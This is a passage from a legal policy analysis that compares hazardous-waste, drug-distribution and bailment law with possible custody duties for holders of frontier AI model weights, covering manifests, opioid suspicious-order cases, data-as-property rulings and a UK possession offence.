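Unlike holders of nuclear material or pathogens, holders of hazardous waste usually want to get rid of it. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 covers waste that is officially listed or is ignitable, corrosive, reactive or toxic. Duties begin with the "generator", whose activity produces the waste, so both making and holding the waste trigger obligations.

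A business's duties depend on how much hazardous waste it generates each month. One that generates no more than 100 kg of ordinary hazardous waste has few duties, one that generates between 100 and 1,000 kg has more, and one that generates 1,000 kg or more has the full set. The limits are much lower for the most acutely poisonous wastes. Generators in the upper two groups need an identification number from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as do companies that transport the waste. A company that runs a disposal site also needs a permit. The law limits how long a large generator can keep waste on its premises, normally to 90 days.

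When the waste leaves, a form called a manifest goes with it. Suppose a metal-plating company sends 20 drums of used acid to a treatment plant. The company writes down what the waste is, how many drums it is sending, who will carry them and where they must go, then signs. The driver signs when collecting the drums and leaves the company a copy. The treatment plant counts the drums and signs for them. If it finds only 19, it must record the discrepancy and try to resolve it with the company or the driver. For waste delivered in bulk, such as a tanker of solvent, a difference in weight of more than 10 percent counts as a significant discrepancy.

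The treatment plant then returns a signed copy, which it has done through an EPA website since 2025. For decades, a large generator that had no signed copy after 35 days had to ask the transporter or the treatment plant what had happened. If it still had none after 45 days, it had to send regulators an exception report, with a copy of the manifest and an account of its efforts to find the waste. A 2024 rule extended these deadlines somewhat. The arrangement is useful because a missing signature prompts an inquiry. If a driver dumps the drums in a river, he cannot produce the treatment plant's signature, and the company that hired him is legally required to follow up.

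The duty passes to whoever receives the drums, and each party keeps its records for at least three years. When the last holder is a landfill operator, it usually has to maintain and monitor the site for 30 years after closing it.

The manifest system tracks only waste that somebody declares. In 2013 Walmart pleaded guilty to federal environmental crimes and agreed to pay more than $81 million to settle criminal and civil cases. Employees without proper training had put hazardous products in ordinary bins or poured them down drains, and stores had sent other products to return centres without the right paperwork. This waste had no manifest, so there was no signed copy whose failure to return could trigger an exception report, and regulators had to find the violations by other means.

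### Superfund and people who no longer hold the waste

A company could follow the manifest rules and still choose the cheapest disposal site, leaving the public to pay when it leaked. The Superfund law of 1980 removes much of the benefit of doing so. It makes several groups liable for cleanup costs at a contaminated site, including its owners and operators, some of the transporters who took waste there, and anyone who "arranged for disposal" of hazardous substances. Lawyers call this last group arrangers.

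An arranger can be liable decades after the waste left its premises, even if it was not negligent and the disposal was legal at the time. If the harm cannot be divided among the parties, the government can recover the full cost from any one of them, which then has to pursue the others for their shares. This liability gives a company a strong reason to check where its waste goes, but it has also led to long and expensive disputes over who should pay.

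The statute refers to substances that the arranger "owned or possessed", so most arrangers held the waste at some point, but courts have read that phrase loosely. In *United States v. Northeastern Pharmaceutical & Chemical Co.* (1986), a federal appeals court held a manufacturer's vice-president personally liable as an arranger for drums of chemical waste that the company had sent to a farm in Missouri. He had never owned or handled the waste himself, but the court regarded his authority over its disposal as the critical fact, which made the trigger closer to control than to possession.

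The Supreme Court limited arranger liability in 2009 in *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States*. Shell had sold pesticide to a distributor in California and knew that some of it spilled during deliveries. The court decided that Shell was not an arranger, because the company had meant to sell a useful product, not to dispose of waste.

A rule like Superfund's would apply to an AI developer that gave its weights to a careless contractor, even if the developer had deleted its own copies. Custody duties alone would cover only the contractor. But Superfund liability normally begins after a leak, and although it can pay for cleaning up soil, nobody can clean up a leaked model in the same way.

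### The physical facts behind the rules

All three regimes depend partly on physical facts that made them practical, one of which is scarcity. Very few plants can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, so regulators can start their records where the material is made. Select agents are harder to contain because several occur in nature, but only a few hundred organisations have a reason to keep them. Hazardous waste is not scarce, and regulators cope partly by exempting small producers and partly by making businesses report on one another's deliveries.

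The material also has to be measurable. A gram of plutonium is the same in any laboratory, and inspectors can check the holder's figure with their own instruments. Waste is almost as easy to measure, since anyone can count drums. The number of pathogens in a vial changes as they grow, so laboratories count vials, but a vial count is a much poorer guide to how much harm a thief could do.

Finally, a loss should be detectable because the material is missing. Uranium that leaves a plant is no longer there to be measured, and a stolen drum of waste never reaches the treatment plant, so an inventory difference or an unreturned manifest is evidence that something has gone wrong. The amount of a pathogen taken may be too small to notice. Copying a model's weights would leave the originals in place, so an inventory would show no difference.

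## Duties along the drug distribution chain

Most holders of uranium or anthrax keep it, but prescription drugs have to reach millions of patients, so US law regulates a chain of holders and makes each one check the next. This is a useful comparison for AI because developers also reach most of their users through other companies. Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act in 1970, partly to keep addictive medicines out of the illegal market, and the Drug Supply Chain Security Act in 2013 to keep fake and stolen medicines out of pharmacies. The 1970 act covers transfers of possession, while the 2013 act mostly covers changes of ownership.

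### The closed system

The Controlled Substances Act divides the legal trade into manufacturers, distributors and dispensers (pharmacies and doctors). All must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and manufacturers and distributors may sell only to other registrants. *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025), a ruling on opioid sales by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, describes this as a closed system for preventing "diversion", the transfer of legal drugs to illicit uses.

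Registrants must take stock every two years and keep records of what they receive and pass on. To sell oxycodone or any other drug in Schedule II, the strictest class for medicines, a seller also needs an official order form from the buyer, which only registrants can get. Manufacturers and distributors report their shipments of these drugs to ARCOS, a DEA database. The DEA inspects registrants, but the Fourth Circuit notes that the agency has too few resources to examine them all properly, so registrants also have to police themselves.

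The text of the act on FindLaw lets three groups possess controlled drugs without registering. The first is a registrant's employees doing their normal work. Their employer already has the duties, so registering every pharmacy assistant would add paperwork without adding anyone new to hold responsible.

Common carriers and warehouses are also exempt when they hold drugs in the usual course of business. A parcel company carries sealed boxes for a day or two and doesn't choose who gets them. The registrant that hires the carrier must pick one with adequate security. But DEA rules require a warehouse to register if it ships drugs directly to other registrants instead of returning them to the company that stored them there.

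The last group is "ultimate users", mainly patients and people looking after a relative's or a pet's medicine. There are too many patients to register, and each has only a small amount. They still may not sell the medicine or give it away.

### Tracing by ownership

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act requires companies to exchange records at each "transaction", which the U.S. Code defines as a transfer "in which a change of ownership occurs". A wholesaler that moves pills between its own warehouses therefore makes no transaction.

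Each package has a serial number of up to 20 characters, which follows a code for the type of drug. The label also gives the lot number and expiry date, in a form that people and scanners can read. A pharmacist who doubts a bottle can check whether the manufacturer ever assigned that number. The check fails if a counterfeiter made the number up, but may succeed if the counterfeiter copied a real one. In that case, finding two bottles with the same number shows that at least one is fake.

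At each sale, the seller gives the buyer the product's details, the date and the names of both parties. The seller also states that it is authorised to trade, that it bought from an authorised company and that it did not knowingly ship a suspect product. Companies in the chain may trade only with partners that have a valid registration or licence.

An ownership trigger leaves out firms that store and ship medicines for someone else. Congress dealt with these "third-party logistics providers" separately. The act bases their licence requirement on possession, and they count as trading partners whenever another company gives them possession of a drug. But the duty to exchange sale records depends on ownership, and the FDA, the US drug regulator, has pointed out that these firms do not have the same tracing duties as owners.

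Electronic tracing of individual packages was due in November 2023, but the FDA has postponed it several times. According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Grants Exemption to Connected Trading Partners*, the extra time ended in May 2025 for manufacturers, in August for wholesalers and in November for pharmacies with 26 or more full-time employees. The FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* gives smaller pharmacies until 27 November 2027, and their trading partners have the same deadline where the exemption applies. According to APCI, a pharmacy cooperative, a pharmacy counts as small if the company that owns it has no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and qualified technicians in total.

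As of December 2026, the full electronic requirements apply to everyone except these small pharmacies and some of their suppliers. Small pharmacies still have to buy from authorised sellers, investigate suspect products and keep access to sale records, according to *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026) by NCPA, a trade association for independent pharmacies.

### One bottle from factory to patient

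Suppose a manufacturer makes a bottle of 100 oxycodone tablets and stores it with a logistics firm, which ships it to a wholesaler. The wholesaler sells it to a large pharmacy, which dispenses the whole bottle to one patient.

| Who holds the bottle | Who owns it | Main duties under the Controlled Substances Act | Main duties under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Register, sell only to registrants, report shipments | Put a serial number on the bottle and give the buyer the sale record |
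| Logistics firm | Manufacturer | Register, because it ships to another company, and guard its stock | Have a licence |
| Wholesaler | Wholesaler | Register, report shipments, check each pharmacy's orders | Check that trading partners are authorised and pass on the sale record |
| Pharmacy | Pharmacy | Register, dispense only on a valid prescription, keep records | Buy from authorised sellers and investigate suspect products |
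| Patient | Patient | No registration, but no selling or sharing | None |

Ownership changes three times, but the act counts only the first two changes as transactions, because it exempts dispensing on a prescription. Possession changes more often, because truck drivers also hold the bottle while it moves between companies.

If a thief takes the bottle from the logistics firm, the sale records would not reveal the theft, because nobody has sold the bottle yet. The Controlled Substances Act is more useful because it requires the firm to guard the drugs, account for its stock and report a theft.

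### Suspicious orders

Distributors must run a system that detects suspicious orders and must report those orders to the DEA, because accurate records for every bottle do not show whether a pharmacy is buying too many. DEA rules describe suspicious orders as those that are unusual in size or frequency, or that depart substantially from a pharmacy's normal pattern.

Reporting a suspicious order does not by itself stop the shipment. In 2007 the DEA clarified that distributors must not ship suspicious orders. Under the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. DEA* (2017), a distributor that has reported an order can either refuse to ship it or investigate, and it may ship only if it finds that the drugs are unlikely to reach the illegal market.

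According to the DEA, the distributor Masters failed to report suspicious orders from "rogue Internet pharmacies" in 2007 and 2008 and filled them without proper checks. Masters settled with the agency in 2009 and used a computer program that held unusual orders for review. But its staff rarely did the investigation needed to clear those orders, according to Justia's summary of the case. The DEA revoked the company's registration, and a court upheld the decision.

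### What ARCOS recorded

ARCOS recorded the opioid crisis in great detail. The Washington Post and a West Virginia newspaper publisher went to court to get the data. The Post counted about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills shipped across the United States from 2006 to 2012, or roughly 36 per person per year.

Some places received far more. Cabell County in West Virginia, which includes most of the city of Huntington, has about 100,000 people. Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Distributors Must Face $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling* reports that the county and city claimed distributors had delivered more than 127 million painkillers there between 2006 and 2014, which works out at about 140 per resident per year. The Fourth Circuit gives 122.1 pills per person, apparently also a yearly average. Between 2001 and 2018, 1,002 people in the county died from opioid-related overdoses.

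The DEA could total each pharmacy's shipments from all its suppliers, but a distributor could not see its rivals' ARCOS reports. Congress did not require the agency to share totals until 2018. However, an expert witness testified that distributors had access to dispensing data that would have identified unusually heavy prescribers, and one pharmacy emailed AmerisourceBergen, a large distributor, a list of doctors who often prescribed "troublesome" drugs. The list included the county's two largest opioid prescribers, who together prescribed more than 24 million pills over their careers there and who both eventually lost their medical licences.

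### How distributors set their own limits

AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson together had about 90 percent of the US opioid distribution market. Each set a monthly limit for every pharmacy and held any order that reached the limit. Staff then decided whether the order was suspicious.

AmerisourceBergen held orders above a limit, which it set at three times the average of a pharmacy's orders over the previous four months. A pharmacy that normally ordered 10,000 pills a month would have a limit of 30,000. If it then ordered 29,000 a month for four months, its recalculated limit would be 87,000. The pharmacy could nearly triple its orders without having any held, and then do so again. Cardinal set its limit at four times the average for pharmacies of similar size, which a single pharmacy could not raise as easily.

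Distributors could also raise the limits by hand. The Fourth Circuit found that they often did so when a pharmacy came close to its limit, which meant they did not have to report its orders. In one email, an AmerisourceBergen employee warned pharmacies that they were near their limits and said they could request an increase. The company also adjusted one pharmacy's limit because opioids were the pharmacy's main business. Less than a year later, the DEA stopped that pharmacy from buying opioids.

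Distributors were unlikely to report an order even when it exceeded a limit. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen recorded 775 such orders from one pharmacy in Cabell County and reported 16 of them, about 2 percent. Some of the others may have been legitimate, since a limit is only a rough screen, but the number of reports looks low for a pharmacy that exceeded its limit so often.

In their defence, the distributors had shown their monitoring programs to the DEA, which did not object to the designs and never set a formula for the limits. The FDA Law Blog, which covers the industry from a lawyer's perspective, complained that the agency had explained its expectations mainly through conference talks, settlements and individual cases instead of a clear regulation.

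### What the courts have held

Cabell County and Huntington sued the three distributors in 2017 for public nuisance, an old legal claim for harm to a whole community. They asked for $2.5 billion for treatment, prevention and other programmes. The trial judge, David Faber, ruled for the distributors in 2022. He held that they only had to avoid supplying pharmacies that were essentially part of the illegal market.

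The Fourth Circuit overturned that ruling in October 2025. It held that distributors must examine every order for signs of diversion, because by the time a pharmacy is plainly serving the illegal market, much of the damage is already done. It also told Faber to consider how raising the limits had affected reports to the DEA, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025).

In November 2026, Faber ruled for the distributors again. His main reason, according to Jenkins (2026) in *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*, was that most doctors had prescribed the pills in good faith under the medical standards of the time. Distributors received bulk orders from pharmacies and never saw the individual prescriptions. Faber concluded that the county and city had not proved that filling those orders was unreasonable. They plan to appeal.

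Courts elsewhere disagree about whether public nuisance law applies to opioid sales. Oklahoma's highest court rejected such a claim in 2021, while federal courts in Alaska, California and Washington state have allowed them to go ahead. The three distributors have agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle claims by state and local governments nationwide. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a group that opposes broad business liability, objects that the common law places no duty on sellers to monitor how people use a product after it is sold. A legislature that wanted AI companies to check their customers would therefore do better to write that duty into a statute than to rely on courts to find one.

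The opioid evidence shows fairly clearly that records alone did not prevent the shipments. It is harder to say how many deaths the distributors or the DEA could have prevented by acting on those records. If Faber is right, most of the pills went to patients whose doctors believed they needed them, and every holder in the chain could have been properly registered. But the top 1 percent of prescribers in Cabell County accounted for more than 40 percent of opioid pills in a given year, so investigating a few doctors and the pharmacies that filled their prescriptions could have made a large difference.

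Pressure from the DEA also seems to have partly worked. McKesson reported almost no suspicious orders in 2008 and 2009 but reported more after the agency reprimanded it. By 2013 it had tightened its procedures and was changing limits less often.

### Checking who receives the weights

In an AI version of this chain, the developer would take the place of the manufacturer. The host would take the place of the logistics firm, since it holds weights it does not own. A business customer would resemble a pharmacy, and the people who use its product would resemble patients.

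The comparison with drug distribution works best for the duty to check the next recipient. Before sending a host a complete copy of its weights, a developer could be required to confirm that the host was registered, met a set level of security and needed the copy. The host would have to do the same before passing the weights to anyone else. This "know-your-recipient" duty applies while the sender can still refuse, so it doesn't depend on finding copies later. It also matters more for weights than for drugs, because one careless recipient could leak the whole model.

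A rule triggered by a change of ownership would miss the transfer from developer to host, because the developer normally keeps its rights in the model. It would also miss many transfers to business customers, because developers usually license weights instead of selling them. The separate licence for drug logistics firms is a better precedent for hosts. It applies to companies because they store and ship other people's goods, so a similar rule would cover a host even though someone else owns the weights.

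A business customer is less like a pharmacy. The hospital in the earlier example never receives the weights, so it has nothing like a pharmacy's stock to guard. The company providing access could still have a duty to watch for suspicious use, such as requests from hundreds of new accounts for help with the same dangerous pathogen. But that duty would depend on providing a service and would apply even if another company held the weights.

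The problem with opioid limits is likely to recur under such a duty. An AI company earns money from heavy users, just as opioid distributors earned money from the orders they were supposed to question. If the company also decides what counts as unusual, it can raise the limit for its best customers. A regulator could set the limits itself or, if it has enough staff to read the reports, require companies to report and explain every increase.

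Drug distribution is no longer a good comparison once a recipient has the model weights. A pharmacy that receives 100 tablets can divert at most 100 before it has to order more, and a distributor can notice the repeat orders. A company that receives weights can make unlimited copies without placing another order, so it can in effect become a manufacturer. A serial number in the file would not help as it does with drugs, because two copies with the same number could both be genuine, and copies are hard to trace in any case.

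The drug exemptions would also need rewriting. The law can leave patients unregistered because they have only a small supply, but a person with a frontier model on a rented server could supply everyone else. An exemption for end users would make sense for people who only have remote access, but not for those who download restricted weights. Employees who can copy the weights might need background checks like those for scientists who work with dangerous germs, even if only their employer had to register. The carrier exemption transfers more easily. A courier with an encrypted drive and no key is much like a driver with a sealed box of pills, except that a thief who steals the drive and later gets the key can copy the weights.

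## Bailment and whether a file can be possessed

The duties on holders of uranium, pathogens and medicines come from statutes. The common law, which judges develop case by case, has a much older set of duties for people who hold other people's belongings. According to Hall's *Bailment Law as Part of a Property-Based Fourth Amendment Framework*, a bailment arises when someone (the bailor) hands over a belonging for a particular purpose and the recipient (the bailee) takes charge of it. A garage with a customer's car and a dry cleaner with a customer's coat are both bailees. If the same law applied to a cloud host with a developer's weights, the host would have to guard them even without an AI statute.

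### What a bailee must do

Indiana's courts apply the usual test for a bailment, which requires the owner to deliver personal property into the bailee's exclusive possession and the bailee to accept it. The parties don't need a written contract, because a court can infer a bailment from their conduct. Shared control isn't enough, because the bailee's possession must be exclusive. A driver who gives the key to a valet has made a bailment, while one who parks in an open car park and keeps the key has usually just rented a space.

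The standards of care go back to *Coggs v Bernard*, an English case of 1703. Bernard had agreed to move some casks of brandy from one cellar to another for free, and he handled one so carelessly that a lot of the brandy spilled. He argued that he owed nothing because nobody had paid him. The court held him liable because he had taken charge of the goods. Chief Justice Holt divided bailments into six kinds, each with its own standard, and rejected an earlier case's suggestion that a bailee must pay even if a thief took the goods through no fault of the bailee.

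| Kind of bailment | Example | Holt's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid safekeeping | Storing a friend's furniture as a favour | Liable only for gross neglect |
| Free loan | Borrowing a neighbour's horse | Liable for even slight neglect |
| Hire | Renting a horse | The greatest care |
| Pawn | Holding a watch as security for a loan | Ordinary care |
| Paid carriage or other paid work | Transporting or looking after goods for a fee | Reasonable care, but public carriers were liable for almost any loss |
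| Unpaid work on goods | Moving Bernard's casks | Liable for neglect |

Judges have since simplified this scheme. English courts now ask whether the bailee took the care the circumstances called for. Many American courts do much the same, although some still vary the standard according to who benefits from the bailment. A paid host would therefore owe at least ordinary care, and would owe more for a frontier model than for a folder of holiday photos. The common law doesn't specify technical measures, so a court might look to something like RAND's security levels to decide how much more care is required.

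Bailment also shifts the burden of proof. Normally, the person suing has to prove that the other side was at fault, but a bailor only has to show that the bailee received the goods and has not returned them. In England, the bailee must then prove that it took proper care or that its carelessness did not cause the loss. In *Houghland v R R Low (Luxury Coaches) Ltd* (1962), a passenger's suitcase disappeared during a coach trip, and the coach company had to pay because it could not show that it had taken proper care. American states differ on how far the burden shifts. In some, the bailee only has to produce evidence of how the loss happened, and the owner must then prove fault.

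The rule is sensible because the bailee usually knows far more than the owner about what happened in its warehouse. But it would help little if someone stole weights by copying them. The host would still have its copy and could return or delete it whenever the developer asked, so there would be no failure to return the goods, which is what shifts the burden.

Bailees are also strictly liable for giving the goods to the wrong person, as Hall explains. If a stranger with a convincing story collects a car from the garage, the garage must pay no matter how carefully it checked. For a host, the equivalent would be sending a model to the wrong customer.

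The duty can extend to a company that the owner never hired. In *Morris v C W Martin & Sons* (1966), a woman sent her mink fur to a furrier for cleaning, and the furrier passed it to a specialist cleaner, whose employee stole it. The English Court of Appeal held the cleaner liable to her, although she had no contract with it. A similar rule for weights would be useful when a host rents machines from a second company, as Fireworks did.

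### A duty to the owner

A bailee owes its duty to the person who entrusted it with the goods, or to their owner, rather than to people the goods might injure. If a thief takes a car left at a garage and runs over a cyclist, the car's owner can sue the garage for the loss of the car, but the cyclist has no claim in bailment. The cyclist would have to sue for negligence, where claims over crimes by strangers often fail. In *Topp v London Country Bus (South West) Ltd* (1993), a bus company left a minibus unlocked with the key in the ignition. Someone stole it and killed a woman on a bicycle, and the Court of Appeal held that the company owed her no duty of care.

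A host's duty under bailment exists for the developer's benefit, which is a serious weakness for AI safety. If criminals stole a model from a host and used it to attack a hospital, the developer might recover the value of its lost trade secrets, but bailment would give the hospital no remedy. The developer could also agree to weaker protection in exchange for a lower price, and cloud contracts commonly cap what a host must pay for a loss.

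A developer that keeps its weights on its own machines is not a bailee, because it holds its own property. Bailment would therefore not cover the company most likely to have the strongest unreleased models.

### Whether a developer delivers anything to a host

When a developer uploads a model to a host, the developer keeps its copy and the host's equipment writes a new one on drives the host already owns. If the developer sent a portable drive instead, the host would be a bailee of the drive. But if the host copied the file and returned the drive undamaged, it would have given back the only physical object it received.

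A bailment can exist even if the owner keeps another copy. If an author leaves a photocopy of a novel with a friend and keeps the original, the friend is a bailee of the photocopied pages, because they are a separate object that the author owns. Uploading a model hands over no physical object, so a court could find a bailment only by treating the digital copy itself as property. If it did, a host like Amazon, which runs models in accounts that their developers cannot enter, might well have exclusive possession of its copy. It would not have exclusive possession of the model, because the developer can still use, copy or sell it.

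English courts have mostly rejected the idea that anyone can possess data. In *OBG Ltd v Allan* (2007), people with no valid authority took over a company and dealt with its contracts. The company sued for conversion, a claim against someone who treats another person's goods as their own. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held by three to two that conversion covers physical goods but not contractual rights.

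The Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to data in *Your Response Ltd v Datateam Business Media Ltd* (2014). Datateam published magazines and paid Your Response to manage its subscriber database. After a dispute over fees, Your Response refused to release the database until Datateam paid. It claimed a lien, the right that lets a garage keep a repaired car until the customer pays. This kind of lien depends on possession, and the court decided that Your Response did not possess the database.

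According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the judges accepted that a company can control electronic information but held that it cannot possess it. Another firm, Osborne Clarke, explained that the court thought data could not be physically possessed apart from the medium that stores it. Your Response could therefore possess its servers without possessing the database on them. The court saw a powerful case for changing the rule but thought Parliament should make the change, according to Mondaq's *Intangible property, such as electronic databases, may not be subject to liens*. Since bailment also requires possession, a host in England is probably not a bailee of the weights it stores.

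### American rulings on records and data breaches

American courts have been more willing to treat files as property. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co.* (2007), an insurer ended its contract with an agent and took back his leased computer system, which held his business and personal records. New York's highest court let him sue for conversion, reasoning that electronic records that were just like printed documents deserved the same protection. The Arkansas Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2016. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's highest court held that police had interfered with a man's possessory interest in his search history just by copying it. That reasoning would suit model weights, since a thief can take everything of value by copying the file while the owner still has the original.

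These cases concern people who take or copy data, but victims of data breaches have tried to use bailment against companies that failed to guard it. In *Krupa v. TIC Int'l Corp* (2023), hackers had allegedly stolen a man's name and social security number from a benefits administrator, along with the data of about 187,000 other people. Judge James Sweeney, of the US District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, described the relationship as one of entrustment, applied bailment law and allowed the claim to proceed. Courts had until then rejected the theory almost uniformly, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Yes, You Are My Data's Keeper* (2023).

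Another judge of the same court disagreed a year later. In *Johnson v. Nice Pak Products, Inc* (2024), employees sued their company after hackers stole their personal information. The judge held that the company never had exclusive possession of the information, because the employees could still use it and give it to anyone they liked. She dismissed the bailment claim but let the claims for negligence and breach of an implied contract proceed. A California federal judge also dismissed a bailment claim over a data breach because it lacked sufficient detail, but allowed contract, privacy and negligence claims to continue, according to Mealey's *Suit Against Relocation Firm Over Data Breach Mostly Survives Dismissal Motion* (2025).

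A developer could give a host exclusive possession of a model's weights, in a fairly ordinary sense, by storing one copy of an old model in the host's archive and deleting the rest. A person cannot do this with a social security number, because they still know it after handing it over. A developer whose model is still in use is much closer to the employees in *Johnson*, because it can give copies to whomever it likes.

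### Justice Gorsuch and stored data

The best-known suggestion that stored data may be bailed comes from Justice Neil Gorsuch of the US Supreme Court. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police had obtained a suspect's location records from phone companies. The majority ruled for the suspect on privacy grounds. Gorsuch, who dissented, would have asked instead whether the records belonged to the suspect under property law, and thought the old principles of bailment might help. The blog Tellus Venture quotes him comparing email to traditional letters, "as a bailment in which the owner retains a vital and protected legal interest".

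Gorsuch returned to the idea in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. The US Supreme Court (2026) held that the police conduct a search when they obtain a phone user's Location History, Google's stored record of the user's movements. The majority again relied on privacy. Gorsuch agreed with the result but argued that the record was the user's property, because the user could edit, export or delete it and Google had promised to protect it from unauthorised access. He compared Google to a valet with a customer's keys. In *Judicial Conservatives Mostly AWOL in Chatrie*, Harper (2026), who believes that stored data is bailed, points out that Gorsuch did not use the word "bailment" this time. Harper also mentions a bipartisan effort in at least one state to recognise bailments of personal information.

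A developer could make a similar argument about weights if its contract let it delete the host's copy and decide who had access to it. But Gorsuch wrote only for himself in *Chatrie*, and he was writing about what the government may search. He pointed out that a person doesn't need "exclusive control" of property to have enough of an interest in it to object to a search, while ordinary bailment requires the bailee's possession to be exclusive. Even if other justices adopted his view, they would not have decided how carefully a host must guard a file.

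### Rivalrous property and the 2025 Act

Crypto-tokens such as bitcoin raised the same problem with more money at stake. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property. A "thing in possession" is a physical object, like a car, and a "thing in action" is a right enforceable in court, like a debt. A bitcoin is neither, and in 2023 the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended that Parliament confirm a third category.

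According to the law firm Freshfields, the commission used three signs to identify such property: it consists of data in an electronic medium, it exists independently of people and the legal system, and it is rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it interferes with another's. A sandwich is rivalrous because two people cannot both eat all of it, whereas any number of people can use the same recipe.

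Wiggin's *Let's make it official* describes a digital file on a hard drive as not rivalrous and places digital files outside the third category. It includes carbon emission allowances, milk quotas and crypto-tokens in that category. The commission's earlier consultation paper, *Digital Assets*, rejected property rights in information as such.

The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* closely follows the commission's draft bill and does not include these three signs. The commission had cautioned against a fixed definition. Under the Act's single substantive provision, a court can no longer refuse to treat something as property merely because it fits neither older category. The Act came into force on 2 December 2025, the day it received royal assent (Yang, 2025, *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*). A minister told Parliament that the bill did not state which assets belonged in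 the new category (Parallel Parliament, *All 9 contributions to the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*).

An English court could therefore decide that model weights are property, although the commission's reasoning points the other way. Even then, a host would not be a bailee, because the Act does not address possession. According to A&O Shearman's *Law Commission final report on digital assets*, the commission considered "control" a better concept than possession for the third category. It defined control as the ability to use a thing and to let others use it or prevent them from doing so. A host has this control over its own copy, but the file has probably already failed the rivalrousness test.

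### Why a token passes and a weight file fails

Suppose Anna has one crypto-token and sends it to Ben. The computers that run the network update their shared record so that Ben's secret key controls the token instead of Anna's, and only one of them can spend it at any time. If Anna then tries to send the same token to Carla, the network rejects the payment because its record shows that she no longer has it.

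Suppose Anna has a weight file and sends it to Ben. Ben's computer writes a new copy, and Anna still has hers. She can send another to Carla, who can send one to someone Anna has never met. Each of them can run the model with its full capabilities, and the others can't stop them. Anna can promise to delete her copy, but Ben has no reliable way to check whether she did.

Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code turns this difference into a legal test. The code is a model law for business transactions that US states can adopt, and its drafters added Article 12 in 2022 for assets such as crypto-tokens. Article 12 applies only to electronic records that someone can "control", and control has four requirements.

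| What control requires | Crypto-token | Weight file |
|---|---|---|
| Power to enjoy substantially all the benefit of the record | Yes, the holder can spend it | Yes, the holder can run the model |
| Exclusive power to stop others from enjoying that benefit | Yes, the network rejects payments without the key | No, the holder can lock only its own copy |
| Exclusive power to transfer control | Yes, the sender loses the token | No, the sender keeps the file and any other holder can send it too |
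| A ready way to identify oneself as having these powers | Yes, by using the key | No, every holder has the same file |

A token stays unique even though its secret key is also a file, which a thief can copy. Copying the key does not create a second token, and once either the thief or the owner moves the token, the network prevents the other from spending it with the old key.

Article 12 treats control as exclusive even when people share it, for example when two directors must both approve a payment. A developer and its host may share control of a model, but their control is not exclusive if a third person has a leaked copy and can run it without their approval. Encrypting the weights helps while the key stays secret, but anyone who has held an unencrypted copy may have kept it. A weight file therefore falls outside Article 12, whose rules on control offer no easy substitute for possession.

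### An offence of possessing an AI model

Criminal law much more readily treats a file as something a person can possess. Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to possess a "thing" made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, or to help create them. Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply such a thing is also an offence. The definition of "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so it can cover model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

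The Act defines the prohibited item broadly enough to include data, without overturning *Your Response* or deciding who owns a file. Parliament could do the same in a law on frontier models. It could also have left possession out. In the same Act, the offence for tools that make fake intimate images is headed "Making or supplying purported intimate image generators".

The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool to do, so a general-purpose model is not illegal merely because an offender could misuse it. The government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026 says that the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. Ministers can also authorise organisations to possess such models for testing. A rule on frontier weights would need a different definition, because their danger comes from the model's general abilities.

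A person who received the item without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person also has a defence if they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the item was. The defendant has to prove either defence. A bailee who cannot return goods is in a similar position, because in both cases the holder is likely to know more than anyone else about what happened.

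Companies that store files for their users have separate protection. A host commits no offence if it did not know what a user had uploaded and promptly removes the file, or blocks access to it, once it finds out. This applies only if the user was not acting under the host's authority or control. Companies that only transmit a file are also protected, as long as they do not choose the recipient or change the content.

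Section 72 was still not in force in late July 2026, so no court could yet have applied the offence. The Act received royal assent on 29 April, and some other parts took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Most provisions start only when a minister sets a date by regulations.

### Knowledge and deletion

English cases on illegal images give some idea of what "possess" might mean. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), a man's web browser had automatically saved images to his computer. The court held that he could not be guilty of possessing copies he did not know existed. In *R v Okoro* (2018), the Court of Appeal explained that prosecutors must prove that the defendant could access the images and knew he had them, but not that he knew what they showed. A defendant who had no idea what they showed has to rely on a defence instead.

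In *R v Porter* (2006), a man had deleted images and emptied his computer's recycle bin. An expert could still recover them, but the Court of Appeal held that the man no longer possessed images he could not retrieve himself. This would be a reasonable rule for when a duty to guard model weights ends. But a cloud company has far better recovery tools than a home user, so it might still possess a deleted file that a home user would no longer possess.

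A knowledge condition would also help with holders who are wrong about what they have, like the laboratories that received live anthrax. If the bank that ends up with a bankrupt developer's servers thinks they are only old office equipment, punishing it for weak security would be unfair. Its duty could start once it knew, or had good reason to suspect, that the servers contained a frontier model.

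The choice between knowledge and suspicion affects how holders behave. Under section 72, an ordinary possessor who ignores obvious warning signs loses the defence. A host keeps its protection until it actually knows, which gives it little reason to look. That may be acceptable for a company that stores millions of customers' private files, many of them encrypted. It would be a poor rule for a host contracted to run a particular developer's model, although it could hardly deny knowing what it had.

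### From a ban to a duty of care

A ban on holding a file is simpler than a duty to hold it carefully. Under section 72, a host that discovers a banned file can comply by deleting it. A host with a lawful frontier model has to keep the model available to customers while protecting it from theft, and the law must specify how much protection is enough.

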